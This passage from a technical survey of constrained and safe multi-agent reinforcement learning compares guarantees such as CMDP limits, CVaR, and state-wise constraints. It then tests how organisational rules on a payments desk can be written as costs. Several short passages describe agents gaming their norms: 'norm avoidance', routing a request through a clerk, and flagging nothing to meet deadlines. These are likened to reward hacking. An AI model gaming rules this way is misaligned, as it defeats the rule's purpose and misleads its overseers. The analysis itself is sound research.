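CybMASDE, a software platform for applying MAMAD, adds a stage for refining the design and retraining the agents. Its developers say they have tested it in scenarios including drone swarms, company networks and cloud services.

Other researchers doubt that anyone should specify the organisation. *s$^3$* (2026) trains swarms of language-model agents with no leader, roles or turn order, and rewards them for helping one another. With matched computing budgets, the trained swarms outperformed the best of the same number of agents trained to work alone. This weakens the case for assigning roles to improve performance, but has less bearing on rules such as separation of duties, which an organisation may want to keep even when breaking them would be more efficient.

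For such rules, MAMAD's final activity raises a problem that AOMEA had avoided. CybMASDE can deploy the learned policies themselves, without a programmer replacing them with agents that carry guarantees. At maximum hardness, action guides left in place after training can still block forbidden acts, but the bonuses for meeting obligations can't ensure that the deployed agents will meet them.

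## Where the views part: what the safety guarantees cover

At maximum hardness, a role in MOISE+MARL rules out forbidden actions at every step. CPO is designed to keep the average cost of each new policy within a limit, while Lagrangian methods are mostly designed to bring that average within the limit by the end of training. A designer could call any of these safe, but in a different sense each time. To compare them, we need to know whether the limit applies to an average or to every step, whether it holds during training, and whether the proof covers the program that people run.

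### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a CMDP limits expected cost to 25 per episode, where an episode is one run of the task, with no discounting. Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%, so its expected cost is also $0.05\times500=25$. Both policies are feasible, and if they earn the same reward, they are equally good under the CMDP.

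That is reasonable if each unit of cost is a euro of damage and the robot works thousands of shifts, because its owner pays about the same either way. But if a cost of 25 means a scratched shelf and 500 means an injured colleague, most people would prefer policy A.

Costs can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality a policy with an average cost of 25 can have at most a fraction $25/k$ of its episodes cost $k$ or more. For $k=500$ this is 5%, so no such policy can have episodes this costly more often than B does. A limit on the average therefore also limits how often high-cost episodes can occur, and a smaller limit is more restrictive.

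Wachi and colleagues describe a related inequality for unsafe states. The probability of entering one at least once in an episode is at most the expected number of steps spent in them. If each such step costs 1 and the limit on expected cost per episode is 0.05, at least 95% of episodes contain no breach. This limit can be too strict. A robot that got stuck in an unsafe state for 100 steps in one episode out of 1,000 would have an average cost of 0.1, twice the limit, although 99.9% of its episodes contained no breach.

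### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, where the designer chooses what share $\alpha$ counts as the worst. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}$$

The threshold $\nu$ separates the worst episodes from the rest, and the formula averages the costs beyond it. For policy A, the CVaR is 25 whatever share of episodes counts as the worst. For policy B, it is 500 for the worst 5% of episodes and 250 for the worst 10%, because half of the episodes in that 10% have zero cost.

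A limit of 25 on the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes would therefore allow A and rule out B. But it would still allow rare disasters. If B reduced its disasters from one episode in 20 to one in 400, the average cost of its worst 5% would be 25, which is within the limit.

Most episodes then contribute little to the estimate, because only five in every 100 are in the worst 5%. If one episode in 400 ends in disaster, a batch of 100 has a 78% chance of containing no disasters, and the estimate would leave the agent plenty of room to take more risks.

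A limit on the variance of the cost would also distinguish the two policies, since the standard deviation of the cost is 0 for A and about 109 for B. But such a limit also penalises a policy for episodes with unusually low cost, which makes little sense for safety.

A stricter rule requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1. Since costs can't be negative, this is equivalent to requiring that no step's cost exceed the remaining budget. The agent then has to keep track of its accumulated cost, which makes a large difference on the fast/slow machine.

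If the machine has no clock and no record of how much of the limit it has used, it must always run slowly, because any fixed chance of running fast will sometimes break the limit. A record lets it use the earlier policy of two fast steps followed by slow ones, which meets the limit in every run and earns 51.4 instead of 40.

### Limits on every step

State-wise constraints suit rules such as "never touch a person", but they need careful wording. Wachi and colleagues list one form that limits the *expected* cost at every step. With a threshold of 0.05, a robot could enter a forbidden area at its tenth step in one run out of 20 and still comply. Another form requires the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability 1, and the threshold can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

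A guarantee of this second kind usually comes from a model of how the agents move. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, divide the work between two levels. A learned policy chooses a nearby target for each robot every few steps, and a hand-designed controller steers the robot there without letting it get too close to anything. For robot $i$ and a neighbour $j$ at positions $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$, the constraint is

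$$h_{ij}=\Big(r_{ij}+d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a}\Big)^2-\lVert\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2\le0$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the minimum safe distance, $d_0$ is an extra margin and $v^2/2a$ is the distance needed to brake from closing speed $v$ at deceleration $a$. A robot that approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to brake. Two such robots with the same closing speed need only 1 metre between them, because both can brake.

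The controller enforces this with a slack variable $\mu\ge0$, which measures how far $h_{ij}$ is below zero. The robots can move freely, but only in directions that keep $h_{ij}+\mu=0$, so whenever $h_{ij}$ rises, $\mu$ must fall by the same amount. The controller also makes $\mu$ change ever more slowly as it approaches zero, which stops $h_{ij}$ from becoming positive.

This protection applies both during and after training, because the controller doesn't depend on what the upper level has learned. Guo and colleagues trained the system with three robots and three obstacles, and report almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 of either. The rates probably fall short of perfect because some assumption in the proof doesn't quite hold in the simulator. One possibility is that the proof treats motion as continuous, while the simulator moves in steps.

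In exchange, the designer has to know the robots' equations of motion and braking power and set the distances by hand. Guo and colleagues also warn that controllers with hard constraints often make agents overcautious, and that agents may block one another in crowded spaces. Their learned upper level is meant to find routes that avoid this.

### How violations add up during learning

Most theorems about learning deal with averages. They follow an agent through $K$ episodes and ask how far the expected cost of each episode's policy $\pi_k$ exceeds the limit $d$. There are two ways to add up the results:

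$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

In the first sum, a cautious policy can cancel out an unsafe one. In the Lagrangian example on the fast/slow machine, the five policies cost 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a limit of 2. The first sum is $8-2-2-2-2=0$, which hides the first policy's violation, while the second is 8. If the cycle repeats for ever, the first sum returns to zero after each cycle, but the second keeps growing.

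In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proved bounds for both kinds of sum. They bounded the second sum for two algorithms that solve a linear programme before each episode and make optimistic assumptions about untested actions. For two Lagrangian algorithms they could bound only the first sum, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

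Both bounds grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, although the bound on the total keeps rising. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the bound for the first two algorithms is roughly $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a tiny problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps, this is about $6{,}300\sqrt K$. If each step costs at most 1, no episode can exceed its limit by more than 10, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 400,000 episodes. The bound on the average excess falls to 1 after about 40 million episodes.

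Later work removed the cancellation for Lagrangian methods. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of order $\sqrt K$ on the second sum in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) answered Efroni and colleagues' question for primal-dual algorithms in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They stress that earlier bounds for such algorithms covered only the final mixture of policies, not the agent's behaviour while it was learning.

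### Learning without violations

An agent can avoid violations altogether if it has a safe policy to start from. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the agent a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses.

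The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It adds a margin to each estimated cost, and the margin shrinks as the agent gathers data. At first, the agent follows only the safe policy. Once that policy's estimated cost plus margins falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the agent can try other policies. It then picks the policy with the highest reward estimate among those whose estimated cost plus margins is within the limit.

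The pessimism slows learning. The bound on lost reward is $H/(d-c_0)$ times the bound for Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms, where $H$ is the number of steps, $d$ is the cost limit and $c_0$ is the safe policy's cost. With ten steps and a limit of 5, the factor is 5 if the safe policy's cost is 3, and 20 if it is 4.5. A starting policy that barely meets the limit is therefore much less useful than one well below it.

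The margins are very large. A step can cost at most 1, but in the same tiny problem, with a million episodes and 95% confidence, the margin on a single step's cost stays above 1 until the agent has tried that action in that state, at that step, about 280,000 times.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a second algorithm for an agent that knows only that a safe policy exists. Its total violation stays below a fixed number however long it runs, but overcautious policies can cancel out unsafe ones in that total, so the agent could still alternate between the two.

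Some newer results allow breaches only at the beginning. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent may exceed the limit during an initial estimation phase, but every policy it runs afterwards is safe with high probability. This guarantee could suit a robot that spends its first weeks in a padded test room.

Other results guarantee only that the final policy is safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that learning with a small permitted violation takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss of reward. This is no more than ordinary reinforcement learning needs. If no violation is permitted, the number rises to about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ measures the size of the feasible region. With ten steps per episode ($H=10$) and $\zeta=2$, that is 25 times as many episodes.

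### A barrier around the limit

These algorithms mostly keep a table of every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with cameras. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove a guarantee for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. They use an existing algorithm called LB-SGD, which climbs the slope of

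$$J(\pi)+\eta\,\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so it works as a barrier. The penalty per unit of cost is $\eta/(d-J_C)$, which rises as the margin shrinks.

On the fast/slow machine, the slope is zero when this penalty per unit of cost equals 6, the correct Lagrange multiplier. With $\eta=0.6$, the machine settles at a cost of 1.9, runs fast 19% of the time and earns 51.4. A smaller $\eta$ brings its earnings closer to 52.

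One large step could jump over a barrier, so LB-SGD estimates the remaining margin cautiously and shortens its steps near the limit. The estimates also have to be more accurate there, so halving the margin multiplies the number of episodes needed for each update by 16, other things being equal.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy during training has an expected cost within the limit and the final policy is close to the best available. The number of samples required grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss of reward, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number by 64. For the best comparable method they cite, the number grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16, but that method guarantees zero violation only on average over training.

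The proof needs a safe starting policy. It also assumes that whenever some costs are near their limits, a change to the policy can lower all of those costs, and that the policy keeps exploring. The last assumption is a problem because softmax policies violate it as they become deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to prevent this, but then every action, including any harmful one, keeps some probability of being chosen.

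The full bound also contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ for a single constraint. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $10^{22}$, which makes the bound useless for deciding how much data to collect. In practice, LB-SGD needs far less data. In a small grid world, it stayed safe throughout and found the best policy with fewer samples than a primal-dual method. Two other methods also stayed safe in that test, but only after the researchers tuned their step sizes by hand, whereas LB-SGD sets its own automatically.

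These results don't guarantee that any individual episode is safe. OptPess-LP and LB-SGD limit the expected cost of each policy they run, so either could follow policy B in every episode, cause a disaster in one out of 20, and still have zero violations by that measure.

### From the theorem to the code

The algorithm people run may also differ from the one the proof describes. At common settings, CPO's worst-case bound allows the agent to exceed the cost limit by more than the largest possible cost, and the practical version adds approximations that the bound doesn't cover. Ni and Kamgarpour add that CPO's guarantee relies on exact gradients, which an agent learning from samples doesn't have. Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO or for TRPO-Lagrangian, a version of TRPO with a learned multiplier.

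| Method | What the limit covers | When it holds | Does the proof cover the code? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | Average total cost | At the end of training, or averaged over it | Only in part | A policy strictly inside the limit; a nearly best response to each price |
| CPO | Average total cost, plus an error term | After every update | No | Feasible start; exact costs and gradients |
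| Constrained Q-learning | Every action | From the first action | Yes for fixed rules, no for rules over several steps | A correct filter that always leaves an allowed action |
| MACPO | Each agent's average total cost | After every update | No, and the proof overlooks teammates' effects on cost | As for CPO |
| MOISE+MARL, hardness 1 | Every action outside a role's list, but no obligations | From the first action | Yes, if the code follows the paper's prose | Guides that fit every situation |
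| OptPess-LP | Average total cost | In every episode, with high probability | Yes, for small problems | A known, strictly safe policy |
| LB-SGD | Average total cost | After every update, with high probability | Yes in form, but with impractical sample sizes | Safe start; a way back from the limit; continued exploration |
| Guo and colleagues' controller | Distances at every step | During training and use | Nearly | Known equations of motion and braking power |

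The methods that protect every action or step all require prior knowledge of what is dangerous. Methods that learn about danger from experience guarantee safety only on average, and their strongest guarantees during learning also require a safe starting policy. No method in the table protects an agent that starts with no knowledge at every step, from the first step onward.

### What happens in benchmarks

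The theorems cover very little of the practical code, so much of the case for these methods rests on tests. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues published in 2019, gave researchers a common set of tasks. Belouadah and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simpler methods can match or beat trust-region methods like CPO. In the original 2017 experiments, however, CPO generally controlled costs better than a learned multiplier.

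Researchers now often use Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite of tasks, with OmniSafe, a library of ready-made algorithms. The suite's locomotion tasks penalise a robot for moving too fast, and its navigation tasks penalise it for entering unsafe areas.

Two sets of experiments from 2026 used Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO and PPO-Lagrangian while testing CSPO, and Liu, Zhang and Cong ran CPO while testing SGPC. The table shows the costs on six tasks whose names match across the two sets, and the last column adds the standard deviation across episodes.

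| Task | CPO, CSPO tests | PPO-Lagrangian, CSPO tests | CPO, SGPC tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 | 35.2 ± 44.0 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 | 1.7 ± 6.3 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 | 61.1 ± 87.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 | 19.4 ± 41.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 | 29.6 ± 108.5 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 | 31.1 ± 36.4 |

In the CSPO tests, CPO met the limit on three of these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on four. Most of the breaches were small. On another task, CarButton, CPO reached 33.3 and PPO-Lagrangian 25.8. CPO's stronger theory therefore didn't make its final policies safer. However, these figures come from the end of training, and CPO's main guarantee covers the policies produced during training.

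The two CPO columns also differ. On the ant, CPO is well within the limit in one set of tests and well over it in the other. The amount of training may explain much of this. In the SGPC tests, CPO was trained for the same number of steps as methods that reuse old data, and Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that it may need more. Its reward on PointGoal was only 7.1 there, compared with 22.6 in the CSPO tests. A finding that CPO breaks its limits therefore partly reflects how much training it had.

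On CarGoal, CPO's cost averaged 29.6 with a standard deviation of 108.5, much like policy B's average of 25 and standard deviation of 109. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means that most episodes had low costs and a few had extremely high ones. The 500 test episodes came from five separately trained policies, so one bad policy may account for most of the high costs. Either way, the average gives a poor idea of what a bystander should expect. It also isn't clear that CPO exceeded the limit on CarGoal, because the margin of error on the mean would be about 10 in each direction if the episodes were independent.

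Belouadah and colleagues report an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps one odd training run from dominating a comparison. For safety, however, the highest quarter matters most. The interquartile mean of policy B's individual episode costs would be zero.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), Feng blames the breaches on updates that always maximise reward up to the estimated limit. These push the policy to the boundary, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to cause a violation. Feng's method becomes more conservative when a violation looks likely, and he reports up to 99% fewer violations than leading methods with similar performance.

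The SGPC tests suggest that extra caution can sacrifice little reward. On PointGoal, CVPO achieved a reward of 26.8 at a cost of 24.9 ± 25.3. SAC-SGPC, one of two versions of the new method, achieved 25.6 at a cost of 12.6 ± 16.7, which is about 4% less reward for half the cost. With a spread that large, some SAC-SGPC episodes probably still exceeded a cost of 25.

When Liu, Zhang and Cong lowered the cost limit to 5, SAC-SGPC's reward fell to 18.7, at a cost of 1.8. TD3-Lag, an ordinary Lagrangian method, earned a higher reward of 22.7 and stayed within the limit at a cost of 4.1. CVPO earned 25.8 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 7.3. A designer who worries about individual episodes can set the limit well below what is tolerable, but how much reward this loses depends on the task and the method.

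### What the constraint records

A constraint can limit only what its cost function or safe set records. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, harm outside the marked areas adds nothing to the cost. Guo and colleagues' controller keeps robots apart but does not stop three of them from parking in front of a fire door. Kalweit and colleagues' car was likewise only as safe as the planner that marked dangerous lane changes.

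A poor record also weakens a limit that would otherwise be right. If a robot's sensors miss half of its collisions, a limit of 25 recorded collisions allows about 50 real ones. Every method in the table would accept a policy that causes that many, and a stronger proof wouldn't help, because it would still apply to the recorded number.

Wachi and colleagues note that some researchers write constraints in formal logic or ordinary language rather than starting from numbers, which makes it easier to include what people know about a task. But a program still has to determine, from the information it receives, whether the agent has broken the rule.

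## Where the views part: can an organisational rule be written as a cost?

A cost function can register a breach only if it can be detected from the state and the actions. A robot hitting a shelf is easy to detect this way. But organisational rules refer to things like who filed a request yesterday and whose instructions count, and critics of CMDPs doubt that a cost can capture these. The simplest test is to try writing one rule of each kind as a cost.

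Suppose five software agents run a small payments desk: a manager, two auditors and two clerks. Any of them can file a request to pay a supplier. Each time step lasts an hour. The table shows one way to encode the desk's rules. In every row, the cost is 1 when a breach occurs and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | What the state must record | Whose actions affect the cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager and the auditors may approve payments | Each agent's current role | The approver's | 0 |
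| At least one auditor is present while the desk is open | The time, and who is present | Both auditors' | 0, or a small share of the time |
| Nobody approves or reviews their own request | Who filed each open request | The approver's or reviewer's | 0 |
| An auditor reviews each flagged payment within four hours | The hours left for each flagged payment | Both auditors', or one's if the case has an owner | 0, or a few a month |
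| Nobody pays a supplier whose account the manager has frozen | Which freezes are in force | The payer's, once the manager has acted | 0 |

### Roles and separation of duties

The rule about who may approve payments is the easiest to express. If the roles never change, the designer can remove approval from the clerks' list of actions and doesn't need a cost. If a clerk sometimes stands in for the manager, the state has to record who currently holds which role, and the cost depends on that record and the approver's action.

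The designer also has to define what counts as an approval. One agent might click a button, while another replies "fine, go ahead" to an email. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) discusses constitutive norms, which settle such questions with rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". If the cost function covers only the button, a clerk can approve payments by email without incurring any cost.

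Whether an approval breaks a separation-of-duties rule depends on who filed the request. When an auditor approves a request, the action is the same whether the auditor or a clerk filed it. If the state shows only that the request is open, no cost function can distinguish the two cases. Recording each filer's name in the state solves this but greatly increases the number of possible states. With 20 open requests and five possible filers for each, there are $5^{20}$ combinations, or about 95 trillion. That is too many for a table with a row for every state, although a neural network that handles one request at a time needs only the filer's name as an extra input.

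An agent can follow this rule and still defeat its purpose, for example by getting a clerk to file a request and then approving it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that learn to game their norms, and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. To catch an agent using a clerk this way, the state would have to record who asked whom to file what, and the designer would have to foresee the need for that record. Human organisations have the same problem with their written rules, so the fault lies more with the rule than with the encoding.

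### Head counts

Suppose each auditor is away for 10% of opening hours. If their absences are independent, both are away $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of the time. If they always leave together, the desk has no auditor for 10% of the time, and if they take turns, it always has one. A cost on each auditor's own absence averages 0.1 per hour in all three cases, so it does not measure whether the desk is covered.

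Individual limits could still enforce the rule, but they would be stricter than necessary. The two auditors can't be away together more often than either one is away, so limiting one auditor's absence to 1% of the time also limits the gap in cover to 1%. But if each auditor were away 10% of the time, independently of the other, the gap would still be 1%. A joint cost, equal to 1 for every hour in which both are away, measures the gap directly. Constrained Markov games already allow costs of this kind.

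A limit can also be too low for any policy to meet. If technical faults that the agents cannot prevent take each auditor offline independently 10% of the time, no policy can keep the gap below 1%, so the problem has no solution when the limit is zero. The designer could instead forbid payments while no auditor is present, a rule the agents can always obey by waiting.

### Deadlines

For the review rule, the state must include a clock for each flagged payment. The clock starts at four, falls by one every hour and disappears when an auditor finishes the review. If it reaches zero first, the cost is 1.

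Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show how to build such a memory automatically. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A program converts the rule into an automaton, a set of conditions with events that lead from one to another. For one flagged payment, the conditions would be "no review due", four that count down the hours left, and "overdue". The learner treats the automaton's current condition as part of the state. The best policy for this enlarged problem is also the best for the original one, in which rewards depend on the agent's history.

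Their paper also gives a good reason to penalise breaches instead of rewarding compliance. The technique they adapted, the restraining bolt, rewards an agent for each step at which its rule holds. A conditional rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" also holds when the agent is nowhere near a tree, so the agent can collect the reward by staying away from its work.

In their example, a merchant gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for delivering each item to market. It starts in an area full of bandits, where it can either fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which never works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed about 103 points per step to make the merchant leave the wood alone. But above 60 points, the merchant does better by staying with the bandits and collecting the reward, so no reward makes it both fight its way out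 and leave the wood alone. By the same arithmetic, a penalty for taking wood, which is the kind of penalty CMDP costs already impose, works at any size above 103 because the merchant gains nothing by staying.

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after another duty is breached. AIhub gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room ahead. On the payments desk, an auditor who misses a review deadline might have to tell the manager within an hour.

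The single rule "never be late" gives no guidance once a review is late, because the run has already failed and reporting the failure can't repair it. Separate costs still give the auditor a reason to report. If a late review has a cost of 1 and a missing report adds another 1, an auditor who is late incurs 1 by reporting it and 2 by keeping quiet. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate their own penalties on contrary-to-duty obligations in case studies with the merchant.

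With both limits at zero, however, a feasible policy never misses a review, so the limits don't restrict what it would do after missing one. If a fault in real use makes a review late, the auditor may be in a situation its training never covered. The designer can deal with this by starting some training runs with a review already overdue.

### Orders

A cost can also express a manager's authority to change what other agents must do, if the state records the manager's orders. When the manager freezes a supplier's account, the account's entry in the state changes from 0 to 1, and any payment to that supplier then incurs a cost of 1. The same message from a clerk doesn't change the entry. The manager has authority in the sense that only the manager's action can change it.

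This works for a fixed list of orders. An order like "Hold anything odd from that firm until I'm back" matches nothing on the list until something, probably a language model, interprets it, and the cost is then only as reliable as that interpretation.

Orders give the agents another way to avoid a rule. If the whole desk shares one reward and one cost, the manager may learn never to freeze an account, because then no one can incur the cost of breaking a freeze. If the auditors decide which payments to flag, they can meet every review deadline by flagging nothing. The designer therefore has to make freezing and flagging duties too, with separate costs for failing to perform them.

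### The defender's reply

A defender of CMDPs can generalise from these encodings. Take any rule whose breaches a finite memory can detect, add that memory to the state, and let $N$ be the number of breaches in a run. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=0\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Pr(N=0)=1$$

because a count can't be negative, and its average is zero only if breaches have no chance of happening. Discounting makes no difference, since every breach still adds something to the total.

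Setting the limit to zero is a strong answer to the complaint that a CMDP with a limit above zero allows nurses to check their own morphine twice a year on average. The number of violations can average zero only if there are none, so averaging is no longer a reason to think CMDPs are unsuitable for strict rules.

Rules with a fixed allowance fit the same pattern. If the desk may skip a second signature three times a month, the state can hold the number of exceptions left, and the cost is 1 if an agent skips a fourth. Wachi and colleagues give a general version for discounted costs, in which the remaining budget $\eta$ starts at the limit and changes at each step according to

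$$\eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c_h}{\gamma}$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of step $h$. A run stays within its limit if $\eta$ never becomes negative.

Finite memory is enough for most rules a payments desk would want, since the desk keeps records anyway. It isn't enough for a duty to review something "eventually", because there is no moment at which that duty is broken. A program also can't easily detect whether someone acted in good faith. But a role guide in MOISE+MARL or a safe action set would fail on these rules too, because both also depend on detecting a breach. CMDPs can therefore express most everyday organisational rules, provided that the designer uses joint costs and puts enough memory in the state.

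### What a cost function leaves out

Permissions do get lost. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that no operator in linear temporal logic over infinite runs can express "it is obligatory that". Suppose such an operator existed and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would mean that the act is not obligatory, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every run. The operator and its negation would then both be true of the runs that comply with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

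Temporal logic can describe which runs break no rule, and a cost function can do the same by assigning a cost to all other runs. But neither can distinguish an act that someone has permitted from an act that no rule mentions. For example, if the manager may waive a review deadline, the cost becomes "1 if the review is late and there is no waiver", and the permission appears only as part of that condition.

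The learner can be trained without the reason for an exception, but the person who maintains the rules needs to know it. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that works out the combined conditions from a list of separate norms. In its basic form, it checks every combination of the facts that describe a state. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million combinations, and with 30 about a billion.

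Norm-guided reinforcement learning avoids merging the rules in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) keeps the norms in logical form and uses a theorem prover to check whether an action would break any of them in the current state. If it would, the agent receives a penalty through a reward function separate from the one for its task. Alcaraz adds a reasoning engine that weighs arguments from several stakeholders to decide whether a norm applies in the circumstances.

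Both approaches make the reasons for a penalty easier to inspect, but somebody often has to write the arguments by hand. In their paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues write that running the theorem prover throughout training is slow and that norm-guided learning neglects rules about time.

A rule is harder to write as a cost when its condition concerns the team's overall behaviour. In *Situational-Constrained Multi-Agent Coordination through Correlated Equilibria*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as an emergency protocol. They write each one as "either the condition does not hold or the requirement is met", where both parts refer to how often the team visits particular states. On the payments desk, such a rule might require that either urgent payments take up less than 10% of the time or an auditor is present at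 least 50% of the time.

| Policy | Time on urgent payments | Time with an auditor present | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 20% | Yes |
| Y | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| An equal mixture of X and Y | 20% | 35% | No |

Under ordinary cost limits, a mixture of two feasible policies is always feasible, because its expected costs lie between theirs. No list of such limits can allow two policies while ruling out their mixture. This restricts what a CMDP can express, but it affects few organisational rules. For example, the rule "An auditor must be present whenever the desk handles an urgent payment" is conditional, but it needs only a cost of 1 for each urgent payment handled without an auditor.

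Zhang and colleagues handle their conditions by minimising a smoothed version of the smaller of two violations, one for each part of the rule. They also require a correlated equilibrium, in which the agents coordinate through shared signals and none can gain by ignoring its signal. The resulting problem is not convex, although they describe it as convex. Policies X and Y both satisfy the rule, but the mixture between them violates it.

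In three small games, their method had average violations of 0, 0 and 0.41. At least one simpler method did as well or better in each game, so the claim that theirs consistently outperforms the others is too strong. But each of the simpler methods failed badly in at least one game, and theirs didn't. Their method computes a single policy for the whole team, which may make it impractical for large teams.

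### When rules conflict

Suppose a flagged payment is an hour from its deadline, and the only auditor online is the person who requested it. Letting the auditor review it would break the separation of duties, and waiting would miss the deadline. If the limit on violations is zero for both rules, no policy is feasible from here, and the CMDP doesn't specify which rule to relax.

Rosen (2026) objects in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* that CMDP methods rely on penalties and thresholds, which don't directly represent an order of priority among norms. In a morality chain, the agent satisfies the most important norm as far as possible, then the next, and pursues its task last. If separation of duties ranked above the deadline, the auditor would miss the deadline. A Team Morality Chain would apply the ranking to the joint behaviour of several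 agents, but it is still a plan and has no results.

A designer can already enforce a ranking of rules by solving several CMDPs in turn. The first minimises the number of breaches of the top rule. The next minimises breaches of the second rule while keeping breaches of the top rule at that minimum, and so on down to the reward.

The weight on breaking a rule can exceed the total weight of all the deadlines in a run and still be too small to make the agent keep the rule. Suppose a run has at most 100 deadlines, and the weights are 1 for missing a deadline and 101 for breaching separation by reviewing one's own request. One breach then outweighs 100 missed deadlines. But if a faster procedure meets one extra deadline in every run and leads to a breach in one run out of 1,000, it adds an expected cost of only 0.101 and removes a cost of 1, so the agent adopts it. The weight on a breach would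 have to exceed 1,000 to prevent this. Rosen hopes to derive weights that are large enough for deterministic policies.

### What a limit of zero costs the learner

The defender's reply relies on limits of zero. These cause trouble for learning because they leave no strictly feasible policy, so Slater's condition fails. Many proofs about learning use both this condition and the size of the gap between the limit and the safest policy's cost.

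One example is the bound on the Lagrange multiplier in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose cost is below the limit by a gap $\varphi$, and let $J^*$ be the best feasible reward. At the right multiplier $\lambda^*$, the dual value equals $J^*$, and no policy can score higher than that. In particular, $\hat\pi$ can't, so

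$$J(\hat\pi)+\lambda^*\varphi\le J^*,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\hat\pi)}{\varphi}$$

If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most $1/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the gap. A gap of 0.1 gives a bound of 10, and a gap of 0.001 gives a bound of 1,000. If the gap is zero, there is no bound, so although a finite multiplier may still exist, the designer no longer knows where to cap it.

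*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) notes that researchers usually treat the gap as a constant and include one divided by the gap in their bounds on lost reward. If the gap is too small, those bounds can be poor. Part of the paper's own analysis uses the condition

$$\rho\ge T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112\,m}$$

where $\rho$ is the gap, $T$ the number of rounds of learning, $H$ the number of steps in a round and $m$ the number of constraints. The gap can't exceed $H$. Even in that best case, one constraint requires $112^4$ rounds, or about 157 million, and halving the gap multiplies the number by 256. With a gap of zero, the condition never holds.

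*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that without Slater's condition, no method that learns from recorded data can guarantee zero violation in general. Its example has no reward, so the agent's only task is to meet the constraint. Exactly one policy does so, and which policy that is depends on hidden yes-or-no facts about the environment. The learner can never be completely sure of those facts from finite data.

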